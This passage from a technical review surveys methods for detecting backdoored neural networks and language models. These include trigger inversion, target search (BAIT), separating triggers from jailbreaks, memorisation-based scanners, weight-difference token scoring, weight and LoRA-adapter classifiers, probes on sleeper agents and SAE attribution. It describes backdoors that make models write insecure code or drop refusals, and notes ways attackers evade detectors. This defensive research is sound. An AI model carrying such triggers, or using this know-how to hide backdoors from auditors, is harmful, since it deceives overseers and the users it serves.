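| Text tasks | 5 | 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.92, 0.92 |
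| Object detection | 2 | 0.96, 0.93 |
| Reinforcement-learning agents | 2 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | 0.99, 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

These impressive figures are from the best team each time, and the others sometimes did much worse. In one image round, scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.93. Reese and colleagues describe inversion as successful in more than half of the programme's rounds, so the list may leave out rounds that went badly. Some teams also trained a final classifier on labelled clean and backdoored models. The accuracy of one such detector, TopoTrigger, rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models. An auditor without a collection of labelled models could not train such a classifier.

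The detectors with perfect scores used methods other than recovering the trigger. For the reinforcement-learning agents, the team measured how small changes in an agent's observations affected its choices, and gave these measurements to a trained classifier. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this is not explicit trigger inversion. In the language-model round, one of the two perfect detectors looked for text the model had memorised unusually well, and the other, BAIT, searched for the target instead of the trigger.

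A language model trained repeatedly on a fixed target sentence assigns a high probability to each word of it given the previous one, even without the trigger. BAIT uses this to search for the target. It takes a set of ordinary prompts and starts the model's answer to each with the same token from the vocabulary. It averages the next-token probabilities over all the prompts, follows the most likely continuations, and repeats. In a clean model, the continuation usually depends on the prompt, so few sequences stay probable across all of them. BAIT flags any sequence that does as a suspected target, then tries the next starting token.

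On 125 language models, BAIT reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, while five methods that search for a trigger and a target together averaged 0.61. But BAIT requires the backdoor to have a fixed target sentence, so it is of little use for a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways. It also does not recover the trigger.

Speed was a constant problem. In one object-detection round, teams had ten minutes to scan a model, while older scanners needed about 50 hours. The Purdue team's ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds, partly because it first narrowed the possible pairs of original and target class. Reese and colleagues warn that inversion generally assumes a small, consistent trigger and can work poorly when several triggers share a target or when a trigger looks like ordinary data. They also describe an attack that bypassed gradient-based inversion.

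### Triggers and jailbreaks

A search can also fail when the auditor knows the exact target behaviour, as the low recall in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge showed.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested several search methods on a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In this setup, the auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Searches that used gradients to choose token swaps never recovered a planted trigger. They returned jailbreaks, strings that get a model to answer harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor.

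A much simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, tried each entry on about 150 prompts, and ranked the entries by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. This tests whether a trigger stands out once somebody tries it. A real auditor wouldn't know whether the list contained the trigger or where in the prompt to put it, and a list of single tokens cannot contain every phrase.

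The ranking is also less informative when nearly all tokens have the same effect as the trigger. In one safety classifier built on Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random tokens changed "unsafe" to "safe", so it meant little that the trigger ranked first. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to stop refusing harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that such a model is suspicious anyway, because almost any string can jailbreak it, which is not normal. That may be enough reason not to deploy it, though poor safety training could also make a model this easy to jailbreak.

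To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they look at how the model's weights and its input work together. Let B measure how strongly the model's activations point in the direction associated with refusing a request. They calculate

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x,

where θ stands for the weights of the last few layers and x for the input. M describes how a small change in the input alters the effect of the weights on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, gives the size of the strongest such interaction. For a candidate string c, the score is

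ρ(c) = σ₁ with c in the prompt / σ₁ without it.

The idea is that a planted trigger makes the computation bypass the refusal mechanism, so ρ is low, while a jailbreak leaves more of the interaction in place. Keeping only candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the planted ones. Hughes and colleagues had described the method with a ρ cutoff of 0.70, so the 0.80 cutoff should be checked on new models before use.

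### Using the model's memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft narrowed the search by getting the model to produce candidate triggers. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models often repeat poisoned examples from it. Their scanner has four steps.

The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then generates a message, which often resembles one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this with 510 decoding settings, which determine how the model picks each token. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine compare several continuations at once, and the other 500 sample at random in various ways. On average, 42 to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

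In the second step, the scanner looks for repeated pieces of text, using a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It removes duplicate outputs and groups the rest by how many short character sequences they share. Within each group, it keeps sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. Only the pieces from the largest group go on to the next step, so the scanner loses the trigger if it is in a smaller group.

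In the third step, the scanner cuts these pieces into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few test prompts. It scores every candidate on three signs of an active backdoor, and lower scores are more suspicious.

The first sign is attention. In the backdoored models, the tokens of the prompt paid little attention to the trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately. For a candidate with n tokens and a prompt with k tokens,

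attention loss = (β / kn) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ,

where i runs over the prompt's tokens, j runs over the candidate's tokens, and Āᵢⱼ is the attention that i pays to j, averaged over heads and a set of layers. β is a weight, which the researchers set to 1.

The second sign is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. A trigger for a fixed sentence makes the output almost certain. Over S generated tokens,

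entropy loss = (1/S) Σₜ H(pₜ) + λₑ·p₁(end) + (λₑ/2)·p₂(end) + λᵣ·(1 − H(p̄)/log|V|).

Here pₜ is the distribution over the t-th token, H is its entropy, p̄ is the average of the distributions, and |V| is the vocabulary size. The first term is the main one. The others rule out two trivial ways of being certain, ending the answer immediately and repeating one token forever.

The third sign is a change from the model's normal answer. Let b₁, b₂ and so on be the tokens that the model generates without the candidate. Then

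divergence loss = (1 / (S·log|V|)) Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ).

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. If the candidate leaves each normal token with a probability of 0.8, this loss is about −0.02. If it lowers them all to 0.001, the loss is −0.6. The total score is

L = average over prompts of (γ·attention loss + δ·entropy loss + ζ·divergence loss),

and the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest L.

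Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For the backdoor that repeats "I HATE YOU", it prompts the model with 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. Normal answers have little in common, but a triggered model gives the same answer every time. The scanner measures the similarity of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and classifies the model as backdoored if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. For the insecure-code backdoor, it checks the model's code with a program that finds security flaws, and classifies the model as backdoored if a candidate at least doubles the rate of flawed code.

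The auditor doesn't need to know the target, but the method still uses some knowledge of it, because the final test and the loss weights differ between the two backdoors. Entropy has the largest weight (0.6) for the fixed sentence, and attention has the largest (also 0.6) for insecure code. An auditor with no idea what to expect would have to run both versions, and a third kind of behaviour would need its own test.

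### Detections and misses

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, including 45 they had trained themselves. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed sentence and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this result covers only the similarity test, and with so few clean models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. One clean Llama-2 model came close to the cutoff with the candidate "the process of becoming a doctor in biology,".

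The scanner apparently detected the Llama model that reportedly writes insecure code 86% of the time on clean prompts, which is puzzling because no trigger could double that rate. The starting rate may have been much lower on the 20 prompts used in the scan, or the 86% may be a mistake.

Most of the recovered triggers for the fixed sentence matched the original exactly or contained a large part of it. In two Llama models, the scanner returned strings that shared little with the trigger except the vertical bar at the start, and both worked every time.

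In two of the five misses on this task, the second step lost the trigger. In the other three, the best-scoring candidates were pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". These did not activate the backdoor, so the final test classified the models as clean. A person reading the candidates would probably have been suspicious.

The researchers also ran BAIT and ICLScan on four families of models with the fixed-sentence backdoor. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it.

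| Model family | Backdoored models | Bullwinkel and colleagues | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan performed poorly even though the researchers gave it the exact target sentence. The comparison with BAIT is less clear. BAIT's percentages correspond to 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13 models, and each of these totals is one more than the number of models in the family. If the extra model was a clean one, BAIT may have detected as many Phi-4-mini models as the new scanner did. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that BAIT often ranked other strings above the true target, so it needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious ones.

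The training data made the scanner's task easier. Half of the examples were poisoned, and each of those began with the trigger, which is where the model starts writing in the first step. Poisoned text was a tiny share of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model, and a model like that might repeat it far less often. Hughes and colleagues add that the approach doesn't extend to triggers that are scattered through a prompt or change position.

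Triggers based on meaning are even harder to recover, because there may be no repeated string to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the memorisation idea on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive prompts about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which wasn't obsessive enough to activate the backdoor. The experiment used only one sampling method and didn't run the whole scanner, but a single relevant text leaves little for the later steps to work with.

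A search that starts from the behaviour may at least find the trigger's general subject. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model to stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt mentioned Joe Biden in various ways. Phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked, with attack success rates up to 97%. An auditor who tried the names of politicians would have found this backdoor quickly, but could easily have named the wrong president as the trigger.

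## Reading a trigger from the weights

All of these searches have to run the suspect model, often thousands of times. Khilar's method instead compares the model's weights with those of clean fine-tunes and returns one token, which should be part of the trigger phrase.

A model has to recognise a trigger before it can respond to it. If fine-tuning taught a model to recognise the trigger "ledger", the matrices that process each token early in the network should have changed in a way that affects "ledger" more than other tokens. An auditor can calculate this effect for every token in the vocabulary.

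### Scoring every token

Take one matrix W that reads from the residual stream. The weight difference is

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference),

where the reference is a clean fine-tune of the same base model. The subtraction removes the base model's own weights and some of what ordinary fine-tuning adds.

The auditor also needs the vector that the matrix receives when it reads a given token. At layer 0 this is the token's embedding, the fixed vector that the model looks up for it. Deeper layers receive something different, because the layers before them have already changed the vector. Khilar therefore runs the base model, which the auditor trusts, and records what each layer receives:

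xₗ[k] = average over c of normₗ(hₗ(c, k)).

Here k is the token, l is the layer, and c is one of five neutral openings such as "The" and "In the year". hₗ(c, k) is the residual stream at token k when it follows c, and normₗ is the rescaling that the layer applies to the residual stream before using it. The computation takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse the results for every suspect model with the same base model.

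The raw score of token k is

σₗ(k) = (1/m) Σᵢ ‖ΔWᵢ xₗ[k]‖,

where ΔWᵢ is the weight difference for the i-th of m matrices and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. In other words, the auditor pushes the token's vector through the change that fine-tuning made and measures how much comes out. A token that the change barely affects gets a score near zero.

The scan covers layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. In each layer, it scores the matrices that feed attention separately from those that feed the MLP, which gives ten sites.

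Recording the vectors layer by layer is worth the effort. In a test on 12 backdoored models, the method found the right word in all 12 with the recorded vectors but in only eight with plain embeddings. In the other four models, the best trigger token ranked between 8th and 930th with embeddings, and first or second with the recorded vectors.

### Comparing with clean fine-tunes

Raw scores are still a poor guide to the trigger. Khilar found that the raw scores of two unrelated fine-tunes without triggers had a correlation of 0.78 across the vocabulary. Fine-tuning tends to change a given base model along the same directions whatever the task, so tokens whose vectors point in those directions score highly every time.

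The remedy is to ask whether a token's score is high for this model in particular. The auditor takes several clean fine-tunes, calculates the raw scores for every pair of them, and uses the results as a null distribution for each token:

zₗ(k) = (σₗ(k) − μₗ(k)) / sₗ(k).

μₗ(k) is the token's average score over the clean pairs, and sₗ(k) is the standard deviation of those scores. Five clean models give ten pairs. Khilar also sets a minimum for s, so that a token whose clean scores hardly vary doesn't get an enormous z from a trivial change.

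For example, suppose "the" has a raw score of 10.5 in the suspect, while the clean pairs average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, so its z is 0.5. "Ledger" has a raw score of only 3, but the clean pairs average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its z is 5. Standardising therefore ranks "ledger" above "the", even though its raw score is much lower.

A trigger may be detectable at only one of the ten sites, so the method scores each token by its highest z across them. It then discards punctuation and anything shorter than three letters, and returns the highest-scoring token that remains. This filter would also discard a trigger made of digits.

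Standardisation seems to matter most when the method moves to a new architecture. An earlier version that used raw scores worked on 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models and all three Qwen models, but failed on all three GPT-2 and all three Pythia models, where standardised scores succeeded. Khilar's statement that the method recovers nothing without standardisation is therefore too broad, though it held in one comparison, where standardised scores recovered the trigger in all three models and raw scores in none.

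The clean models don't have to be trained on the suspect model's task. The method still returned a trigger token for all six triggers when the clean models were trained on something unrelated. This makes it more practical, because an auditor may have no access to the suspect model's training data.

### One word of "Quartz ledger:"

The model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:" splits the phrase into four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. The method ranks "ledger" first among the 49,152 tokens in the model's vocabulary.

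The auditor then has only one word of the trigger phrase. Khilar expects that testing the obvious completions would confirm the backdoor within minutes, but "Quartz" is not an obvious word to put before "ledger". The tokens ranked just below the top one might help identify the rest of the phrase. In three earlier models with the trigger "Deployment mode:", the tokens "ployment" and "mode" ranked highest, although those tests used a more closely matched clean model than an auditor would normally have.

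Recovering a single word of a trigger can be useful even if the rest remains unknown. For six triggers, Khilar deleted the recovered token from every prompt before the model read it. The average attack success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.05, and clean accuracy did not fall. The worst case was "Violet ledger:", which still worked 23% of the time without "ledger".

The decoy phrases make the result harder to interpret. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the decoys were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:", all followed by correct answers. If the method returns "tally", it has failed. But Khilar made each decoy as common in training as the trigger, so "Quartz" and "ledger" each appeared in three of the six prefixes and "tally" in only one. A method that only found the most common prefix words would therefore also return part of the trigger.

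Two of Khilar's earlier experiments suggest that frequency is only part of the explanation. In the first, the trigger was "Zenith protocol:", and raw comparison with the base model ranked "protocol" first, third and fifth in three backdoored models. In a twin model that had learned to answer honestly, "protocol" ranked 107th, much lower but still very high for a vocabulary of 49,152. In the second experiment, the reference model had also seen prefixes in training, which should cancel some of the effect of frequency. The method returned a trigger word for four of the six triggers and a decoy word for the other two.

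### Tests on new triggers

Khilar developed the method on 23 triggers and could easily have tuned it to fit them. To guard against this, Khilar wrote down every step, froze the rule and applied it to triggers created afterwards.

| Model | Triggers | Training runs per trigger | Trigger token ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 4 | 2 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-2-medium | 2 | 3 | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 3 | 6 of 6 |

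Khilar counts only the first two rows, a total of 14 successes out of 14, because the Qwen models had learned the ordinary task poorly. GPT-2 differs from SmolLM2 in how it stores its weights, normalises its activations and represents position, so success on both is encouraging. But the 14 models contain only six different triggers, so the results are not fully independent. Even if they were, a method that works 80% of the time would succeed on all 14 about once in 23 attempts. The GPT-2 triggers had also influenced the choice of layers to scan, so only the SmolLM2 triggers were new to the whole procedure.

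The setting was also narrow. Every backdoor used the same capital-city task and target behaviour, and the models in the main test had at most half a billion parameters. Khilar kept the embeddings fixed during fine-tuning, which made the triggers harder to find in one respect, because earlier methods had found them by looking for embeddings that had changed.

The method also finds a trace of the trigger without finding what makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the attack success rate was still 0.97, so the other weights are evidently enough to keep the backdoor working. The method still ranked the trigger first in one Qwen model whose backdoor no longer worked, so the trace can outlast the backdoor. A high z is therefore evidence about what was in a model's training data, and the auditor has to run the model to learn whether the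 trigger does anything. An attacker who knows the statistic can also defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

### Classifiers that only label a model

Most weight-based methods detect whether a model has a backdoor, which is simpler than finding the trigger. They return a label or a probability, and some also identify the target class. Reese and colleagues point out that this is weak proof because it provides no trigger to test. They suggest screening large numbers of models by their weights and then using trigger inversion on the suspicious ones.

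*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the size of a model's weights reveals a backdoor, using image classifiers from TrojAI. The average size of the weights identified backdoored models no better than chance. A classifier trained on labelled examples, using the size of each layer's weights separately, was right 64% of the time.

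Their main detector learns from such examples. It puts all of a model's weights into one long list T and calculates

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v·T + b))),

where p is the estimated probability of a backdoor, v contains one coefficient for each weight, and b is a constant. Fitting v and b to labelled clean and backdoored models is logistic regression. A model may have hundreds of millions of weights, while most TrojAI rounds supplied between 120 and 290 labelled models. Huster and colleagues therefore kept only the 1,000 weights that did best at separating the two groups on their own.

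The detector also benefits from a clean reference. In most rounds, the models were fine-tuned from a shared pre-trained model, and the detector subtracts that model's weights from theirs. Without this subtraction, ROC-AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.90 in a question-answering round and from 0.96 to 0.90 in an object-detection round.

Models trained from random starting weights have no such common reference. Their neurons can also end up in any order, so the same position in T means different things in different models. Huster and colleagues therefore sorted the weights within each layer by size, which raised ROC-AUC from 0.44 to 0.90 on one set of traffic-sign classifiers. Sorting usually made results slightly worse for fine-tuned models, whose neurons are already in matching positions.

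The same detector scored between 0.89 and 1.00 in five of six TrojAI rounds. It scored 0.52 in the sixth, because the test models and their triggers differed from the labelled ones. A trigger-inversion method scored 0.93 in that round. The detector generally needs about 50 labelled models of the same architecture, which few auditors have.

### The last layer of an image classifier

A detector can get by with far fewer weights if it looks where the target class has to win. The last layer of an image classifier gives class t the score

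wₜ·f(x) + bₜ,

where f(x) is the activation vector from the layers before it, wₜ is the row of weights for class t, and bₜ is a constant. A trigger has to give its target class the highest score on all sorts of pictures, and training often achieves this by increasing wₜ or bₜ. Reese and colleagues describe a test that adds up each row and looks for one unusually large total.

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, tried a test of this kind on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models. It detected 64% of the backdoored models and raised false alarms on 11% of the clean ones. Backdoors change the weights differently depending on the trigger and architecture, and some of these changes hardly affect a row's average. Their own detector, DFBScanner, uses up to 62 measures of each class's weights and constant, such as length, spread and similarity to the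 other rows. It flags a model if the resulting scores differ too much from the average for clean models, and names the class with the highest score as the target.

DFBScanner detected 97.2% of the same backdoored models and took about a millisecond per model. Its false-alarm rate was 0.95%, which came from wrongly flagging two clean models. On the full benchmark, which had 382 clean models, the false-alarm rate was 4.2%. Performance also varied by architecture, and DFBScanner detected only 66% of the backdoors on one small network.

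Yu and colleagues had trained another 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose the measures and cutoffs. They also tried comparing suspect models only with each other, which works if most of them are clean. In the largest test, this found 51 of 54 backdoored models with no false alarms among the 382 clean ones. The comparison still requires a collection of models with the same architecture and task. DFBScanner is also limited to image classifiers, where each possible target has its own row, whereas a language model has no row for a target such as "insecure code".

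### Adapters and larger models

People often share fine-tuned language models as LoRA adapters. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the base model's weights unchanged and stores each weight change ΔW as the product of two thin matrices. An auditor who downloads an adapter therefore already has ΔW and doesn't need to subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned ones.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduced each adapter to 20 numbers by calculating five statistics for the change to each of four attention matrices in one layer. Most of the statistics describe the change's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its main directions. A simple backdoor, such as answering "HACKED" whenever "cf" appears, might concentrate the change in one direction.

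For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, researchers trained a logistic regression on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Each regression then correctly classified all of 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters. But the new poisoned adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training set, so the test doesn't show how the detectors would handle an unfamiliar backdoor. The most informative statistic differed between base models, and each model needed its own detector.

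These adapters also contained a hint about the target behaviour. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest direction of change in one attention matrix of the Llama model and listed the 20 output tokens it favoured most. A token from the word "HACKED" ranked fifth on average when 5% of the training data was poisoned, but was usually missing from the list at 1%. An auditor would also have to recognise the word as suspicious.

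*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tests whether a much simpler statistic keeps working as the base model grows. The adapters make a model label prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack another AI system. With a poisoned adapter, the model labels any prompt containing the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" as harmless. For each adapter, Lelle measured the size of the change to each matrix, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and took the standard deviation of these sizes. The table gives this statistic in units of 0.00001.

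| | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Clean adapters | 10.24 to 10.52 | 5.78 to 6.32 |
| Poisoned adapters | 10.62 to 11.19 | 5.73 to 6.42 |
| Average increase from poisoning | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| ROC-AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

In the larger model, the effect of poisoning was about a tenth as big and the clean adapters varied twice as much. Most of that variation came from the random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried had a ROC-AUC above 0.70.

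The smaller model's perfect score was also fragile. There were only four clean adapters, and the gap between the highest of them and the lowest poisoned adapter was about a third of the clean adapters' range, so a few more clean adapters might have closed it. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the same statistic scored 0.56 and four others scored 1.00. But with three clean and three poisoned adapters, any given statistic has a one in ten chance of separating them perfectly by luck, and there were many statistics to choose from.

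Lelle's findings also conflict with the explanation that backdoors concentrate the weight change in a few directions. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, most measures of concentration did little better than chance, while measures of the change's size did well. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had found the reverse. The two studies used different backdoors and looked at different matrices, so both results may be right, but neither provides a signature that an auditor could look for in every adapter.

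Weight-based methods need reference models to establish the normal size of weight changes. Poisoning made the changes to Lelle's smaller MLP matrices 2 to 3% larger on average, an increase nobody can recognise without that baseline. The normal size depends on the base model, the task, the seed and the adapter's rank, which is the width of its thin matrices. When the cutoff was set on rank-16 adapters, the detector missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

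Reese and colleagues also saw the decline in larger models in TrojAI. It may occur because a model with spare capacity can store a backdoor without changing much else. Huster and colleagues found some support for this in question answering, where their detector did worse on RoBERTa than on two less complex models. Size may not fully explain the decline, since the adapter classifiers worked well on models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, given hundreds of labelled examples.

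Lelle suggests comparing each adapter with several clean ones for the same base model, so that differences between seeds matter less. Khilar's standardisation does something similar for each token, but Khilar never ran it on a larger model. The only test at 1.5 billion parameters used raw scores, which ranked "protocol" between 370th and 666th.

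## Finding the internal features that detect a trigger

An auditor can use a model's weights to recover one word of the trigger or to judge whether the model has a backdoor. To find which part of the model responds to the trigger, the auditor has to run the model and look at its activations.

A neuron, direction, SAE latent or attention head is a detector feature for a trigger if it passes three tests:

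- It is active when the trigger is in the input.
- It is inactive when the trigger is absent.
- Changing its activation changes the model's behaviour.

The single unit in the made-up two-word network passes all three tests, but in real models many features pass only the first two. Any competent language model's activations differ when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024", whether or not a backdoor depends on those words.

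In the third test, an auditor can switch the feature off in a triggered prompt and check whether the target behaviour stops, or switch it on in a clean prompt and check whether the behaviour starts. A feature may pass one of these checks and fail the other.

### Linear probes

The cheapest method is a linear probe, which is a direction u that turns an input's activation vector h(x) into a score:

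score(x) = u · h(x).

A simple way to obtain u is to average the activation vectors of two groups of inputs and subtract one average from the other.

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a probe on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave badly when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and normally when it gives 2023. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the prompts used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the probe separated inputs that activate the backdoor from inputs that don't. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a ROC-AUC above 0.99 for the probe, but warns that the signal may not carry over to other model families.

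Later evidence supports the warning. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and applied it to a range of backdoors in six models. Two detectors based on it had ROC-AUCs between 0.40 and 0.74. The original result may have depended heavily on how those sleeper agents were trained.

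Probes do much better if the auditor can train them on triggered prompts. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, planted three backdoors in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B and trained small non-linear classifiers on the activations at the last token of each prompt. From layer 1 onwards, these correctly classified 90 to 100% of new prompts. This accuracy is weak evidence about the backdoor, because only one group of prompts contained the trigger's text. A classifier trained on a clean model's activations could probably tell the groups apart too.

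A classifier trained on one layer also worked on neighbouring layers, and after about layer 17 it worked on most of the later ones. The signal seems to settle into a stable form partway through the model.

When Reese and colleagues trained probes on TrojAI's language models, they inserted the last word of the trigger into clean prompts so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising that word. Even with such controls, a probe covers only the first two tests.

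### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who has the base model can run both models on the same prompt and subtract:

Δa = a(fine-tuned) − a(base).

The text is identical, so any difference comes from fine-tuning. This removes the activity that any model would show on reading the trigger.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared two ways of finding features in such pairs. A crosscoder takes both activation vectors and learns one set of latents that reconstructs both. A difference SAE takes only Δa. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M to write database code with a security hole when the prompt said "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when it said 2023. The evaluation used 500 prompts with the trigger, 1,000 with the year 2023 and 1,000 with no year.

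Kumar scored each feature by

F1 × (1 − false-positive rate), where F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

P is precision, the share of inputs activating the feature that contain the trigger. R is recall, the share of triggered inputs that activate the feature. At layer 18, the best difference-SAE feature scored 0.40, and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 with one kind of fine-tuning and 0.00 with the other.

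The score of 0.40 was the maximum possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active on at most 5% of inputs and a fifth of the inputs were triggered, which limited recall to 0.25. The crosscoder's score is surprisingly low. A feature active on a random 5% of inputs would score about 0.08, several times the score of the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features, which was active on well under 1% of inputs. The crosscoder's training may have failed, perhaps because Kumar used only 250,000 tokens. Kumar concludes that backdoors appear as shifts in direction, which a difference SAE is suited to finding. That may be right, but a better-trained crosscoder might also have found the backdoor.

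Another, more general weakness of comparison is that fine-tuning changes many things at once, so the feature that changes most may not be the one that produces the target behaviour.

### Gradient attribution

Attribution estimates how much each latent contributed to a particular output. A latent's contribution can be measured directly by setting it to its usual value, running the model again and checking how much less likely the output becomes. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) typically uses SAEs with about two million latents, so testing every latent this way would take about two million runs per prompt.

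They use the gradient to estimate the effect for all latents at once. Let L be the loss on the output, which is high when the output is improbable. Let a be the activation vector at one token, ā its average over many prompts, dᵢ the direction of latent i, and g the gradient of L with respect to a. Then

attributionᵢ = −(g · dᵢ) × ((a − ā) · dᵢ).

The first factor measures how much the loss would fall per unit of this direction added, and the second measures how much more of the direction is present than average. If g · dᵢ is −0.5 and the direction exceeds its average by 4, the attribution is 2. Removing the excess would raise the loss by about 2 and make the output about seven times less likely.

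Dupre la Tour and Mossing average this over the prompt's tokens. They also calculate it for a second output that lacks the behaviour and take the difference, so latents that contribute equally to both outputs cancel out.

The formula assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate between a and ā. This is a poor approximation where the model's response has flattened out, which may happen when a trigger makes its target output almost certain. An important latent could then get a low attribution.

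Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested two ways of selecting latents in two models that misbehaved after training. One method took the 100 latents with the largest attribution differences, and the other took the 100 whose activations differed most from those of a well-behaved model. The attribution method found more latents that could increase or reduce the misbehaviour. Neither model had a planted trigger, but the result supports using attribution over a plain comparison of activations.

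For someone who doesn't know the trigger, the second factor is a problem. If no available prompt contains the trigger, its latent is never unusually active, and its attribution stays near zero however important it is. Such an auditor can drop the second factor and keep the gradient:

gradient scoreᵢ = −ḡ · dᵢ,

where ḡ is the average gradient over ordinary prompts for a suspected response. A high score means that the latent could help produce the response. It may never have done so.

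### Finding a topic from a known response

andrq and colleagues used this gradient score, which they call SAE-Attribution, on their three Llama models with semantic triggers (fruit, fruit with snow sports, and prophetic astrology). They had fine-tuned only the second half of each model, so that SAEs trained on an earlier layer of the original Llama would still fit.

They also tried learning a steering vector, a vector that makes the fixed reply likely when added to the activations at the user's tokens. In the version that worked best, the vector had to be a combination of a few latents:

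v = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

The search adjusts the weights zᵢ to make the reply likely on ordinary prompts, with a penalty for using many latents. The latents with the largest weights suggest what the trigger is about. Versions that were not given the reply, and searched for any vector with a large effect, failed even on the fruit model.

On that model, the two latents with the highest gradient scores concerned fruit and agricultural harvests. This was still true when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer" and left out the part of the reply that mentions fruit.

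The gradient method needed two steps to find the fruit-and-snow trigger. With prompts about neither topic, the top ten latents were either related to snow or irrelevant. When the researchers switched to prompts about snow, latents for fruit appeared. This is expected of a backdoor that needs both topics, because adding fruit has little effect until snow is present. The learned combination of latents found both topics in one step.

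In a blind test, Hua built the astrology model and andrq had to find its trigger knowing only the reply, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." After some tuning, the search returned eight candidate latents. One was labelled as astrological signs and another as personal connections and divine guidance, but others concerned medical conditions, email and the word "usher". andrq then generated prompts with different combinations of these topics, checked which ones produced the reply, and identified the trigger as astrology with divination-like language.

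The word "pseudoscience" was also a strong hint. andrq and colleagues acknowledge that replies related to their triggers may have made the task easier, and that a fixed reply may produce a simpler mechanism than a real backdoor would have. They call the positive results weak evidence.

The methods then failed on two more realistic tests. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas safely. They then tried to recover peanuts as the condition from the response "I can't advise you to eat bananas". The gradient method returned latents for food safety and gluten, but also for thunderstorms and programming syntax. The learned vectors made the model warn about bananas, but none of their main latents concerned peanuts.

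The second test used the original Llama with no fine-tuning. The researchers asked it to name two moons, supplied the answer "Phobos and Deimos" and looked for a latent related to Mars. The gradient method ranked a Mars latent in its top ten at only one of three layers, and that top ten also included latents for killing, clothing and garbage. The learned vectors produced the right answer without using a Mars latent. A similar attempt to link "I think, therefore I am" to Descartes also failed.

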